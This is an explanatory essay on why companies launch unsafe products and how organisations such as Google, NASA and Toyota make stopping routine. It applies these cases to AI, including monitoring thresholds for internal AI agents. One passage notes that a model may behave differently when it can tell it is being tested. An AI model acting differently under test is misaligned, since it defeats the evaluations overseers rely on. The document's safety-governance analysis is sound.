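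Small distortions add up when a warning passes through several people. Suppose each of three managers passes on four out of five warnings. About half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the top, even though each manager is fairly honest. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004) write in *Why didn't somebody tell me?* that when large projects go wrong, senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware of it.

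### When the warning arrives and nothing happens

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, went live with serious faults on 1 October 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recounts that outside consultants had warned of many of the problems in late March, and that some senior White House officials heard about their report in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. After the launch, a White House spokesman said that nobody had anticipated the size and scope of the problems.

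Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, describes the deaf effect as a failure of managers to hear, accept or act on reports of trouble. The name comes from researchers who interviewed auditors of software projects. Cuellar tested the effect with a decision much like the one a company faces when a product breaches a risk threshold. Each of 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems while senior managers were pressing to put the system into use. The students could launch it or delay it for more testing.

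Cuellar varied how credible the person making the report was and whether reporting problems was part of that person's job. Both affected whether the students thought the warning was relevant, and students who thought it was were more willing to hold the system back. Their decision also depended on how much risk they saw and how much they were willing to take. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), Lee, Cuellar and colleagues also found that people ignored warnings from someone who lacked credibility or a formal role. Men were more likely than women to ignore such warnings because they saw less risk and were more willing to take it. An earlier experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), found that the gender of the person giving the warning also affected how relevant it seemed.

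A person's standing is a poor measure of the danger they are reporting. A junior engineer may be the first to see a fault precisely because she works closest to it. Managers of large projects still have reason to consider who is giving a warning, because they hear many concerns and would never launch anything if they delayed for all of them. A limit set in advance helps because the manager can ask whether the product exceeds it instead of how far to trust the engineer.

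Credibility and a formal role do not guarantee that managers will listen, either. Boisjoly was a seal specialist warning about seals, and his managers overruled him. *Deaf effect for risk warnings* examines why managers ignore even credible internal auditors, and whether it matters if they see the auditor as a partner or as an opponent who wants to expose their failures. Cuellar's later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), found that an illusion of control and a highly political workplace also made managers more likely to ignore bad news. Managers who feel sure they can fix a problem after launch have less reason to delay.

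### Who makes the final call in technology companies

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people at companies with 300 to 300,000 employees. In most of the disputes the interviewees described, the product team made the final decision. On one generative AI product, for example, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team accepted stricter limits elsewhere but kept the disputed function, which it considered an exciting feature to sell.

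Some companies had formal release reviews, in which particular people had to approve each stage. These gave the ethics staff more influence, but a compulsory review can still have no power over the launch. The scientist who was told that their findings didn't matter worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures.

One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called a change a legal requirement, it would go ahead however much executives disagreed. Another said that without a legal risk, there was virtually no way to make a change that clearly harmed the product's results. Ethics staff also gained power during a crisis, when bad publicity was already hurting the company. Staff learned to plan around these limits, and some scaled back their requests in advance because they expected a refusal. The records of such a company would contain few overrides, since people had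 dropped their strongest objections before anyone could override them.

Not everyone resented the arrangement. Many interviewees accepted it, not out of fear but because they saw their job as supplying good information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against usefulness and cost. But this means a company can have capable safety staff and still have nobody who considers it their job to stop a launch.

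In interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, people working on generative AI at different companies said that some of the faults that dominated the news after a release were already known internally, but the companies had not prioritized fixing them. Silence was therefore not always the main problem. The study builds on earlier interviews by Ali and colleagues (2023), who also found that companies' ethics principles and procedures had become detached from what happened to their products.

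For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who worked on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. They asked how developers noticed, ranked and reduced risks, rather than who approved a launch. Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's performance or the business. Twenty-two said safeguards added to engineering costs, 10 said reducing risk competed with business priorities, and 9 had put off reducing risk because of time pressure.

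Fifteen people also described risks they did not consider their responsibility, because another team had built the component or because the risk fell outside their job. One called himself "the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not consider a priority. These problems could persist even if nobody felt afraid or disloyal about raising them. IBM had an internal AI ethics board at the time, but the researchers did not assess how well it covered such risks.

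Both studies rely on what employees said about their own work. Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product teams on the other side of the disputes, who might have described some of the same requests as vague or unreasonable. Most of the disputes concerned issues such as fairness and offensive output, and took place before most AI companies had published limits on dangerous capabilities. The studies are good evidence of how launch decisions work when safety staff can only advise, but weaker evidence of how they work at a company where a written threshold requires a delay.

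### Pressure on people who leave

Employees who resign over a decision they could not change may still be unable to speak about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. After the press reported these terms, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it, because few would risk losing much of their savings.

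The same month, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future, more capable AI systems. He wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous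 debate was crucial.

More safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2026. Axios named Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios did not report why they left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused some of its work on Astra. If he is right, the prospect of resignations gives safety staff some influence over decisions they have no formal power to stop. But Freedman is an outsider, and OpenAI said it paused the work because of the model's possible cyber capabilities.

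Departures are weak evidence unless people explain them. AI researchers change jobs for many reasons, including better offers from rivals, and four departures mean little unless we know how many safety staff the company employs and how often its other employees leave. Leike's resignation is more informative because he gave a reason soon after leaving, although this is one person's account. Low turnover is also inconclusive. Staff may stay because the company listens to them, because their unvested shares are valuable, or because they have stopped expecting to change anything. When someone who objected to a launch leaves, the company loses a person who might have objected to the next one.

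## What does a delay cost a company, and how does money shape the decision?

Even if employees report every problem and managers listen, a company can have a financial reason to launch an unsafe product. The company pays the cost of a delay, but other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

In an invented example, launching a product on time carries a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and the company would bear 20% of that harm through compensation, fines and lost business. Delaying the launch would remove the danger but cost the company $100 million. Society's expected loss from launching is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so society would be better off if the company waited. The company's expected loss is 20% of that, or $40 million. It launches because doing so leaves it $60 million better off on average than delaying.

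Everyone in this example is honest and judges the odds correctly, so a better risk estimate would not change the decision. With these costs and odds, the company would delay only if it bore at least half the harm, because 2% × 50% × $10 billion = $100 million, the cost of the delay. If its share stays at 20%, it waits only when the chance of harm is above 5%, whereas society would wait above 1%. Between those two figures, a company that keeps its promise to delay gives up money.

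Some harms are too large for a company to bear half of them. A company worth $3 billion cannot pay more than 30% of a $10 billion loss, whatever a court orders. The financial case for waiting also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If waiting only halved the risk, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm, and it would make financial sense only if the company bore all of the harm.

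The example assumes that society loses as much from a delay as the company does. If customers buy a rival's product instead, the rival gains some of what the company loses, so society loses less. If the product would have saved lives, society may lose more.

### What investors do when a product is late

Researchers have used event studies of share prices to estimate what a delay costs. They take the change in a company's share price around an announcement and subtract the change they would have expected from the market's movement. They attribute the remainder, called the abnormal change, to the announcement.

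Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised date for a new product. On average, the companies lost 5.25% of their market value, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The size of the loss depended partly on how competitive the industry was and how large and diversified the company was.

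Hendricks and Singhal later studied profits at more than 450 listed companies that had delayed products between 1987 and 2003, according to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*. Over about three years around the announcement, the median fall in return on assets was between 2.7% and 3.4%. Shareholder value fell by about 12% on average, which the researchers considered a rational reaction to the damage to profits. Software and hardware companies were particularly vulnerable, because their products soon become obsolete and customers may buy from a competitor instead of waiting.

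More recent delays have also cost shareholders money. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, found that product delays lowered the market value of large American companies between 1999 and 2018. When Boeing delayed its 787 airliner, its suppliers lost market value too, including some that had no part in the aircraft. The first delay had a larger effect than a later one. Investors may react less once they have come to expect delays, although this evidence comes from a single aircraft.

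These studies give managers good reason to expect a penalty for delay, but they don't measure the cost of delaying for safety. According to Georgia Tech, common causes of delay include poor management, bad coordination and a lack of resources. Investors learn from such a delay that the company is less competent than they had thought, so the share price may fall for that reason as well as because of lost sales. If a company delays because a product has breached a published risk threshold, investors learn that the product is more dangerous than they expected, but also that the company keeps its word. The net effect on the share price could be better or worse than the average in these studies.

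The 1997 study also measured the cost of missing an announced launch date. A company that announces a date only after finishing its safety tests would still lose sales by waiting, but it would have no public deadline to miss.

### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Share prices can influence safety long before anyone proposes a delay. Financial analysts forecast listed companies' earnings each quarter, and investors can react sharply when a company falls short. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's summary *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

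Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether companies trying to avoid such a miss have more workplace injuries. They linked US government injury records from 2002 to 2011 to the finances of 868 companies. They focused on companies that matched the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since managers who finish just above a target have often made an effort to reach it.

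UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at workplaces of companies that met or narrowly beat the earnings forecast, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%. Among the companies under pressure, injuries were higher when output per employee was higher and when the company cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

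The link between narrowly meeting the forecast and injuries was weaker where injuries cost the company more. This was the case in states where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more, and among companies that depended on government contracts. Governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. This is what we would expect from the invented example, because a company that bears more of the harm has more reason to prevent it. The link was also weaker where unions were strong.

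The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the earnings target caused the injuries. Companies that narrowly missed a forecast were presumably under similar pressure but were counted in the comparison group, so the companies that just reached theirs may have had more managers who were willing to cut corners, for whatever reason. Still, injuries were higher at companies that just reached their targets than at those that missed them, which would not be explained by struggling companies being more dangerous in general. The findings on spending and workload also fit Caskey and Ozel's explanation.

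Pollution resembles the harm a product does to strangers more closely than workers' injuries do. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to missing a forecast than in quarters when the result was not close.

Attention from investors does not always make companies less safe. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts can therefore provide useful outside scrutiny, even though their forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners. In another study, mentioned by UCLA Anderson Review, safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. The companies no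 longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, but their new owners may also have wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

### Stock options and product recalls

Pay can give a chief executive more reason to take risks than the company itself has. A stock option, for example, is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Its holder gains if the share price rises above that price, but does not have to buy if it falls.

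Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive holds options to buy them at $100. If the company delays a launch, the price stays at $100. If it launches on time, there is a 98% chance that the price rises to $101 and a 2% chance that an accident cuts it to $40. A share would then be worth $99.78 on average after a launch (0.98 × $101 + 0.02 × $40), so a shareholder would prefer the delay. But exercising an option would bring in 98 cents on average after a launch (0.98 × $1) and nothing after a delay, so the chief executive would prefer to launch.

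Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, studied whether paying chief executives in stock options was linked to product recalls. Their sample covered 386 chief executives of American companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. These companies made food, drinks and medical devices (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*). The researchers compared the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years with recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall.

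*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) found that the link was weaker for executives who had been in the job longer and almost disappeared for founders who still ran their companies. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. This may matter for AI companies, since founders run several of them, but a founder can also be more attached to a product than a hired manager.

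The pay came before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused the pay. However, a board that wants bold decisions may offer more stock options and also encourage risk in other ways, and the study cannot fully separate these effects. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Adam Wowak himself cautioned that options are not always to blame for recalls.

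In 2005 American companies had to start counting stock-based pay as an expense, which made options less attractive to them for reasons unrelated to safety. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) used this accounting change as a natural experiment, and their earlier summary, *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020), reports that workplace misconduct became less frequent and less severe afterwards. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between pay and recalls, provided that nothing else that changed around 2005 explains the improvement. However, it concerns the treatment of employees, not product safety.

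Stock options for ordinary employees seem to work differently. O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy (2025) used the same rule change and found that giving options to rank-and-file staff reduced injuries, which they attribute to better cooperation and to employees staying longer. This does not show that equity makes an AI company's staff more willing to delay a launch. Factory workers who take more care protect themselves and their colleagues, whereas engineers who support a delay may lower the value of their own shares to protect people outside the company.

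Paying executives in shares would remove the lopsided reward of an option, because shareholders lose money when the price falls. Gilroy quotes Adam Wowak as suggesting that restricted stock, which executives receive only after meeting certain conditions, is arguably more balanced, although the researchers did not study it. But shares align an executive's interests only with those of the company. In the first example, a chief executive paid entirely in shares would still launch, because the company bears only a fifth of the harm.

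### What the rise in Anthropic's shares can show

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. Its shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and closed 15.9% higher (AP, *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*, 2026). The opposite happened to the average company in Hendricks and Singhal's study. A single day's rise cannot show that investors reward delay, though it would help safety if they did.

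In the essay announcing the delay, Dario Amodei also proposed new regulation, said that more than 100 additional employees were moving from building models to safety and security work, and introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next. Investors may have liked one of these and disliked the delay. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, but some investors may have bought shares because they thought its technology was further ahead than they had realised.

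Many other technology shares rose that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.35% after an investment bank praised one of its AI models, and that two makers of data storage gained more than 10%. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. Subtracting that from Anthropic's gain leaves about 14%, but the index is a poor guide to how an AI company's shares would otherwise have moved, because investors were buying AI shares in particular that day.

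Anthropic's shares had also been moving by large amounts without any delay to explain it. The company had joined the stock market only on 19 November. The next day its shares traded about 10% lower (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026), and on 24 November they fell below their $83 offering price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). On 27 November, the last trading day before the announcement, they rose 10.98%, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) called their best day so far. Some purchases were also unrelated to news. Reuters cited an estimate that index funds, which have to buy the shares in the index they track, could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

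Event studies reduce this noise by averaging over many companies. Suppose a typical share moves by about 3% on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons. Across 101 independent announcements, the noise in the average shrinks to 3% ÷ √101, or about 0.3%, so a fall of 5.25% stands out. With one announcement there is nothing to average, and Anthropic's trading history was too short to show how much its shares moved on an ordinary day. The shares might have risen further without the delay.

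The event also differed from those Hendricks and Singhal studied. Anthropic mainly put off training, which brings in no revenue until much later. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that the company also postponed some product launches. The delay was voluntary, so it does not show how investors would react to a company that had breached a threshold and had to hold back a finished product.

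OpenAI's decision to drop a model in September 2026 came closer to that, but OpenAI had no listed shares to show how investors reacted. American share indexes slipped on the day of the reports, the Nasdaq by only 0.09%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) linked the fall to both AI safety warnings and weak consumer confidence. Neither that day's trading nor that of 30 November shows whether investors punish or reward caution.

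Nolan describes Anthropic's delay as its first major public decision about releasing a model since its shares began trading. The delay came 11 days after the listing, so it is weak evidence of how the company will behave once it has quarterly forecasts to meet. A harder test would be a finished model that breaches a threshold near the end of a quarter, when Anthropic needs the revenue to reach its forecast.

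## Where is stopping already routine, and what makes it work?

Some organisations routinely stop work, even though each stop costs them money. Google's engineers suspend updates to online services that have failed too often, launch teams call off rocket launches because of wind and lightning, and workers on Toyota's assembly lines can halt production. Most of these stops deal with dangers that are smaller or better understood than the worst risks from AI, so only some of what makes them work is likely to transfer to AI.

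### Google's error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure that a company agrees to tolerate in an online service over a set period. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from its book on running reliable services, presents it as a way to settle a recurring conflict over releasing new code. Google judges product developers largely on how fast they release code, and site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, on how seldom those services fail. Every release can cause an outage, so the engineers want fewer releases than the developers do. Without an agreed measure, the result may depend on who negotiates better.

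Product managers start by setting a target, such as 99.9% availability. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that three groups approve it. The product managers agree that anything worse would be unacceptable to users, the developers agree to reduce risk once the error budget (the 0.1% of unavailability the target allows) runs out, and the reliability engineers agree that they can meet the target without burning out. The groups then write down what will happen when the budget runs out and who will do it. Monitoring software tracks the budget, so no group can adjust the figures in its favor.

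A service's error budget is the amount of failure its reliability target allows. Over 28 days, a 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of complete failure. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once. Developers can keep releasing while some of the budget remains. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires the team to halt all changes and releases if the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, and to resume only when the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs.

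Suppose a service with this target has had no recent failures, and a faulty release takes it down for 15 minutes on day 3. That uses 37% of the budget. Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong, for any incident that uses more than 20%. An 8-minute outage follows on day 11, and releases continue because 17 minutes remain. A 22-minute outage on day 20 brings the total to 45 minutes, about 5 over the budget, so releases stop. The four-week window moves forward each day, and on day 31 it no longer includes the first outage. If nothing else has failed, the total falls to 30 minutes and the freeze ends after 11 days.

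Suppose the product team has promised to show a new feature at a conference on day 25. Under Thurgood's policy the feature has to wait, because it fixes neither an urgent bug nor a security flaw. If the team disputes the calculation or the freeze, the chief technology officer decides. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) describes another exception, called a silver bullet, which gives product managers a very limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem that records how the override became necessary.

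Other policies leave more to judgement. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which half of a service's requests fail for an hour, using about 70% of its 30-day error budget. Ordinary background errors use another 50%, so the service is over its limit. Releases still continue if engineers have found and reversed the faulty change and think it unlikely to recur. If nobody can find the cause, feature releases stop after a week. The policy deliberately favours speed, which is reasonable when the result of a wrong decision is another hour of failed requests. It would be a poor rule for a product that could kill people, because engineers can wrongly believe they have fixed a fault, as NASA did several times with the O-rings.

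Hilton and colleagues warn that if developers keep writing new features during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and several will probably break when releases resume. The time is useful only if developers spend it on reliability. Thurgood's policy describes the halt as permission to do this work and explicitly not as a punishment.

The budget can also change behaviour before it runs out. Google says that as it gets low, developers start asking for more testing themselves because they don't want to lose their next launch. That depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches. Google is describing its own method, so its accounts are better evidence of how a freeze should work than of how often teams keep to one under pressure.

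### Launch limits in spaceflight

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that a rocket, its ground equipment and the weather must meet before liftoff. Artemis I had close to 490 such criteria, and its launch team monitored about 12,000 measurements, according to Sempsrott's *Problem Solvers Prepare for Artemis Launches*. NASASpaceflight's *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign* (2023) describes software that continuously checks hundreds of measurements and flags any that leave their permitted range.

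NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* rules out a launch for 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, unless certain measurements show that it is safe. It also rules out a launch if the temperature has stayed below a set minimum for 30 minutes. That minimum ranges from 38°F to 49°F, depending on wind and humidity. The Artemis II team therefore did not have to argue for a temperature limit the night before a launch, as Challenger's engineers did. The weather team reports any other concerns to the launch director, who decides whether to launch.

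The launch director also polls the team before the final ten minutes of the countdown, and the answer has to be a unanimous "go". NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) recounts what led up to the poll on 1 April. At 5 p.m. there was a problem communicating with the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. Nobody had shown that the system would fail, but NASA was not going to launch without assurance that it would work. Engineers devised a test and had confirmed by 5:15 that the equipment was ready. The team later extended a planned hold to finish its preparations, the director took the poll, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35, 11 minutes into a two-hour window.

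Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden of proof in 1986. The Artemis II countdown still involved judgement. A battery in the crew escape system appeared warmer than expected, and engineers decided that the sensor was probably at fault and carried on. They may well have been right, but a team that explains away an odd reading should check its explanation after the flight, because otherwise the next odd reading will be easier to dismiss.

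Launch teams use these rules routinely. *Weather Delays on Space Launch and Recovery Operations* (Maier, 2015) reports 779 countdowns at Cape Canaveral and the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center between 1988 and 2013, of which 522 led to launches and about a third did not. *Space Weather Support to Launch* (Winters, 2015) attributes nearly half of the cancelled attempts over a similar period to weather. An Associated Press analysis in CBS News' *For Space Shuttle, Delays Are Typical* found that only 47 of the first 118 space shuttle missions left on the day originally scheduled. The astronaut Steve Hawley went through 13 delays in five flights.

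Stops are also usually short. On 13 May 2026, NASA and SpaceX called off a cargo flight to the International Space Station because of bad weather for the second time, and aimed to try again no earlier than two days later (Spaceflight Now, *For a second time, poor weather scrubs Cargo Dragon mission launch*, 2026). Equipment faults can cause much longer delays. On 21 February, two days after the successful second rehearsal for Artemis II, helium stopped flowing properly to the rocket's upper stage. NASA (2026) announced that moving the rocket back indoors for repairs would rule out a March launch, but immediately began preparing for the move to keep an April launch possible.

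Stopping a launch can be uncomfortable even where it is routine. Joe Pavicic, who worked on the engines for Artemis I, recommended a no-go when a sensor indicated during one launch attempt that an engine was not getting cold enough. In NASA's *I Am Artemis*, he recalls thinking of everyone who had come to watch, including his family, and feeling "I'm the guy". He later became a project engineer and helped write new launch criteria for Artemis II. A publicity profile of one engineer cannot establish that nobody at NASA is penalized for a no-go, but it covers his work after launch day, when a penalty would be likely to appear.

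The space shuttle programme delayed most of its launches and still lost two crews. Its managers stopped for rain and leaky valves but kept flying with eroded O-rings and falling foam, for which no one enforced a limit. Evidently, routinely stopping for familiar problems doesn't by itself lead managers to stop for unfamiliar ones.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota lets the workers who assemble its cars call for the line to stop. A worker who notices a defect, or cannot finish a task properly in time, pulls a cord or presses a button that lights a signal called an andon, and a team leader comes to help. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until the problem is solved.

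A worker who pulls the cord does not have to prove that the car is dangerous, or even know what is wrong with it. The decision to let the car continue passes to someone with more authority. Reporting the problem is part of her job, so it isn't an act of dissent, and Cuellar's experiment suggests that managers will take her report more seriously for that reason.

The assembly line has a large advantage over a rocket or an AI model because its tasks repeat so often. Workers get a lot of practice at calling for help and soon see how their team leader reacts. If a manager sighed every time someone pulled the cord, workers would quickly learn to stop pulling it.

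### Microsoft and Uber

Technology companies have also stopped work on a much larger scale, usually after something has gone badly wrong. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then chairman, sent employees a memo on "trustworthy computing", telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The following month Microsoft halted development of new Windows features. For roughly two months, thousands of engineers took security training, worked out how an attacker might get in and searched existing code for flaws.

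The halt delayed the next version of Windows for servers but did not make it secure. In August 2003, a few months after that version went on sale, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the review had missed. The more lasting change came in 2004, when Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. This set of security tasks runs through a product's development and ends in a review before release. It gave later teams a reason to stop without an order from the chairman, which the first halt had required.

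Uber suspended its self-driving tests on public roads after one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its conclusions in November 2019. It found that the probable cause was that the car's operator had failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that, because of an inadequate safety culture, Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

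The investigation found that several decisions had removed layers of protection. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Managers rarely looked at recordings from the cameras inside the cars, which could have shown them that operators were using their phones.

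Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, after a nine-month pause, with two people in each car and the factory-fitted braking switched on. By the time the NTSB reported, the company had also begun to build a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks, and the NTSB recommended that it complete the system. These changes directly addressed the findings and required no new science, so Uber could have made most of them before anyone died.

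Senior people at both companies ordered the halts after the harm was public, when continuing would have been hard to defend, and not because a product had crossed a limit set in advance. The stops at Google, Cape Canaveral and Toyota happen before most of the harm and usually don't require courage from senior people.

### What the routine stops have in common

Each routine practice starts from a limit that people agreed on before they knew whose work it would delay. Product managers at Google can argue for a looser target, and NASA's engineers can argue about how much wind a rocket can withstand, but they do most of this arguing before the launch is at stake.

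Crossing the limit triggers a set consequence, though it is seldom completely automatic. Google has a chief technology officer to settle disputes, NASA has a launch director, and Toyota has a team leader. Work stops unless someone with authority decides to continue, so anyone who wants to go ahead has to make the case for it.

People stop more often when stopping causes little disruption, and frequent stops make each one less disruptive. If a stop takes a few minutes or a couple of days, people will call one over a modest doubt, and if they do so often, nobody stands out for it. Planners also learn to expect delays. Artemis II had a two-hour window on 1 April and more launch opportunities over the following days, so an engineer could raise a doubt without asking for the whole mission to be abandoned. A company that announces a single launch date and books a stage for it makes any later delay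 more disruptive.

The person who calls the stop also faces no penalty. This is probably the easiest feature for organisations to promise and the hardest for them to verify. A written rule helps because an engineer who reports a wind reading above the limit is giving a measurement, whereas Boisjoly was giving an opinion that people could hold against him.

It's hard to say how much each feature contributes, because these practices are well known for seeming to work, and organisations that tried them and gave up are less likely to have written books about it. The shuttle programme is a useful exception, since it had written limits, polls and frequent delays and still went badly wrong.

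### How much of this carries over to AI models

Error budgets work because failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them and still meet a 99.9% target, and its engineers soon find out whether a fix has worked. The most serious risks from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, cannot be managed this way. A company cannot accept a few such events before freezing releases, and a few years without one would be little evidence of safety, just as 24 safe flights were for the shuttle.

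The idea of a budget to spend is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a team that far exceeds it has probably been too cautious and could have released more. If an AI company treated catastrophic risk this way, every near miss that did no harm would become a reason to go faster. Google doesn't seem to apply the idea to its own worst failures, either. *Embracing Risk* says that if an app showed one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down would be appropriate while engineers investigate. The chapter also acknowledges that harm to users and loss of trust are hard to measure, which is why Google counts downtime.

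Google also has a safe way to loosen targets that AI companies often lack. *Implementing SLOs* recommends loosening a target when a service keeps missing it but customers are satisfied and the engineers are not overworked. Customers notice outages, so their satisfaction is independent evidence that the target was too strict. An AI company can't use customer satisfaction this way to judge whether its limit on help with biological weapons is too strict.

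Launch commit criteria are a better model because they are based on conditions that come before an accident, not on accident counts. An AI company can similarly measure how often its safeguards fail to block dangerous requests in tests, or how much of its own AI agents' activity goes unmonitored. Suppose it requires monitoring to cover 99.9% of what its agents do internally. If they take a million actions in a day and the monitoring misses 5,000, coverage is 99.5%, and the company suspends the agents' access until engineers have closed the gap. Deciding to stop requires no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The stop might last hours, and stops like it could happen often enough to become routine.

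The link between a measurement and the danger is less certain for AI than for a rocket launch. Engineers can test at what concentration hydrogen ignites, but nobody can run the equivalent test for an AI catastrophe. The 5,000 missed actions may all be harmless, or one of them may cause a catastrophe. Unlike wind, a model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. An AI company therefore has less reason than a launch director to trust a reading just inside the limit, and should probably set its limits with a wider margin.

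Delays are also likely to cost more, because a model that lacks adequate safeguards has to wait until someone builds them. In that way it is more like the helium fault than the storm, since bad weather passes on its own. Smaller and more frequent releases would lower the cost of each delay and give people more practice at accepting delays. But they could also let the limit slip gradually, as NASA's did with the O-rings, so a company has to keep comparing new versions with the original limit.

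Rehearsal can make up for some of the missing practice. The Artemis I launch team planned 20 simulations before the flight, and trainers introduced faults for the team to handle. An AI company could give its staff a made-up test result above the risk threshold a week before a pretend launch. It would learn whether they know who has to hold the release and whether anyone tries to talk that person out of it. Because no revenue depends on a drill, a good performance would be only modest evidence of what people would do in a real launch, but a bad one would be worth knowing about.

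An AI company could adopt two of these features now, however poor its risk estimates are, because neither requires measuring catastrophic risk. The first is the default that NASA applied to the flight termination system, under which a launch waits unless someone can show that a required protection works. OpenAI's pause in some of its internal work with Astra in August 2026 came close to this. The second is protection for the person who calls the stop. The company would still have to apply both features specifically to rare and serious dangers, because NASA's experience of delaying the shuttle for rain did not ensure that its managers would delay it for those dangers too.

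## Who should have the power to stop a launch?

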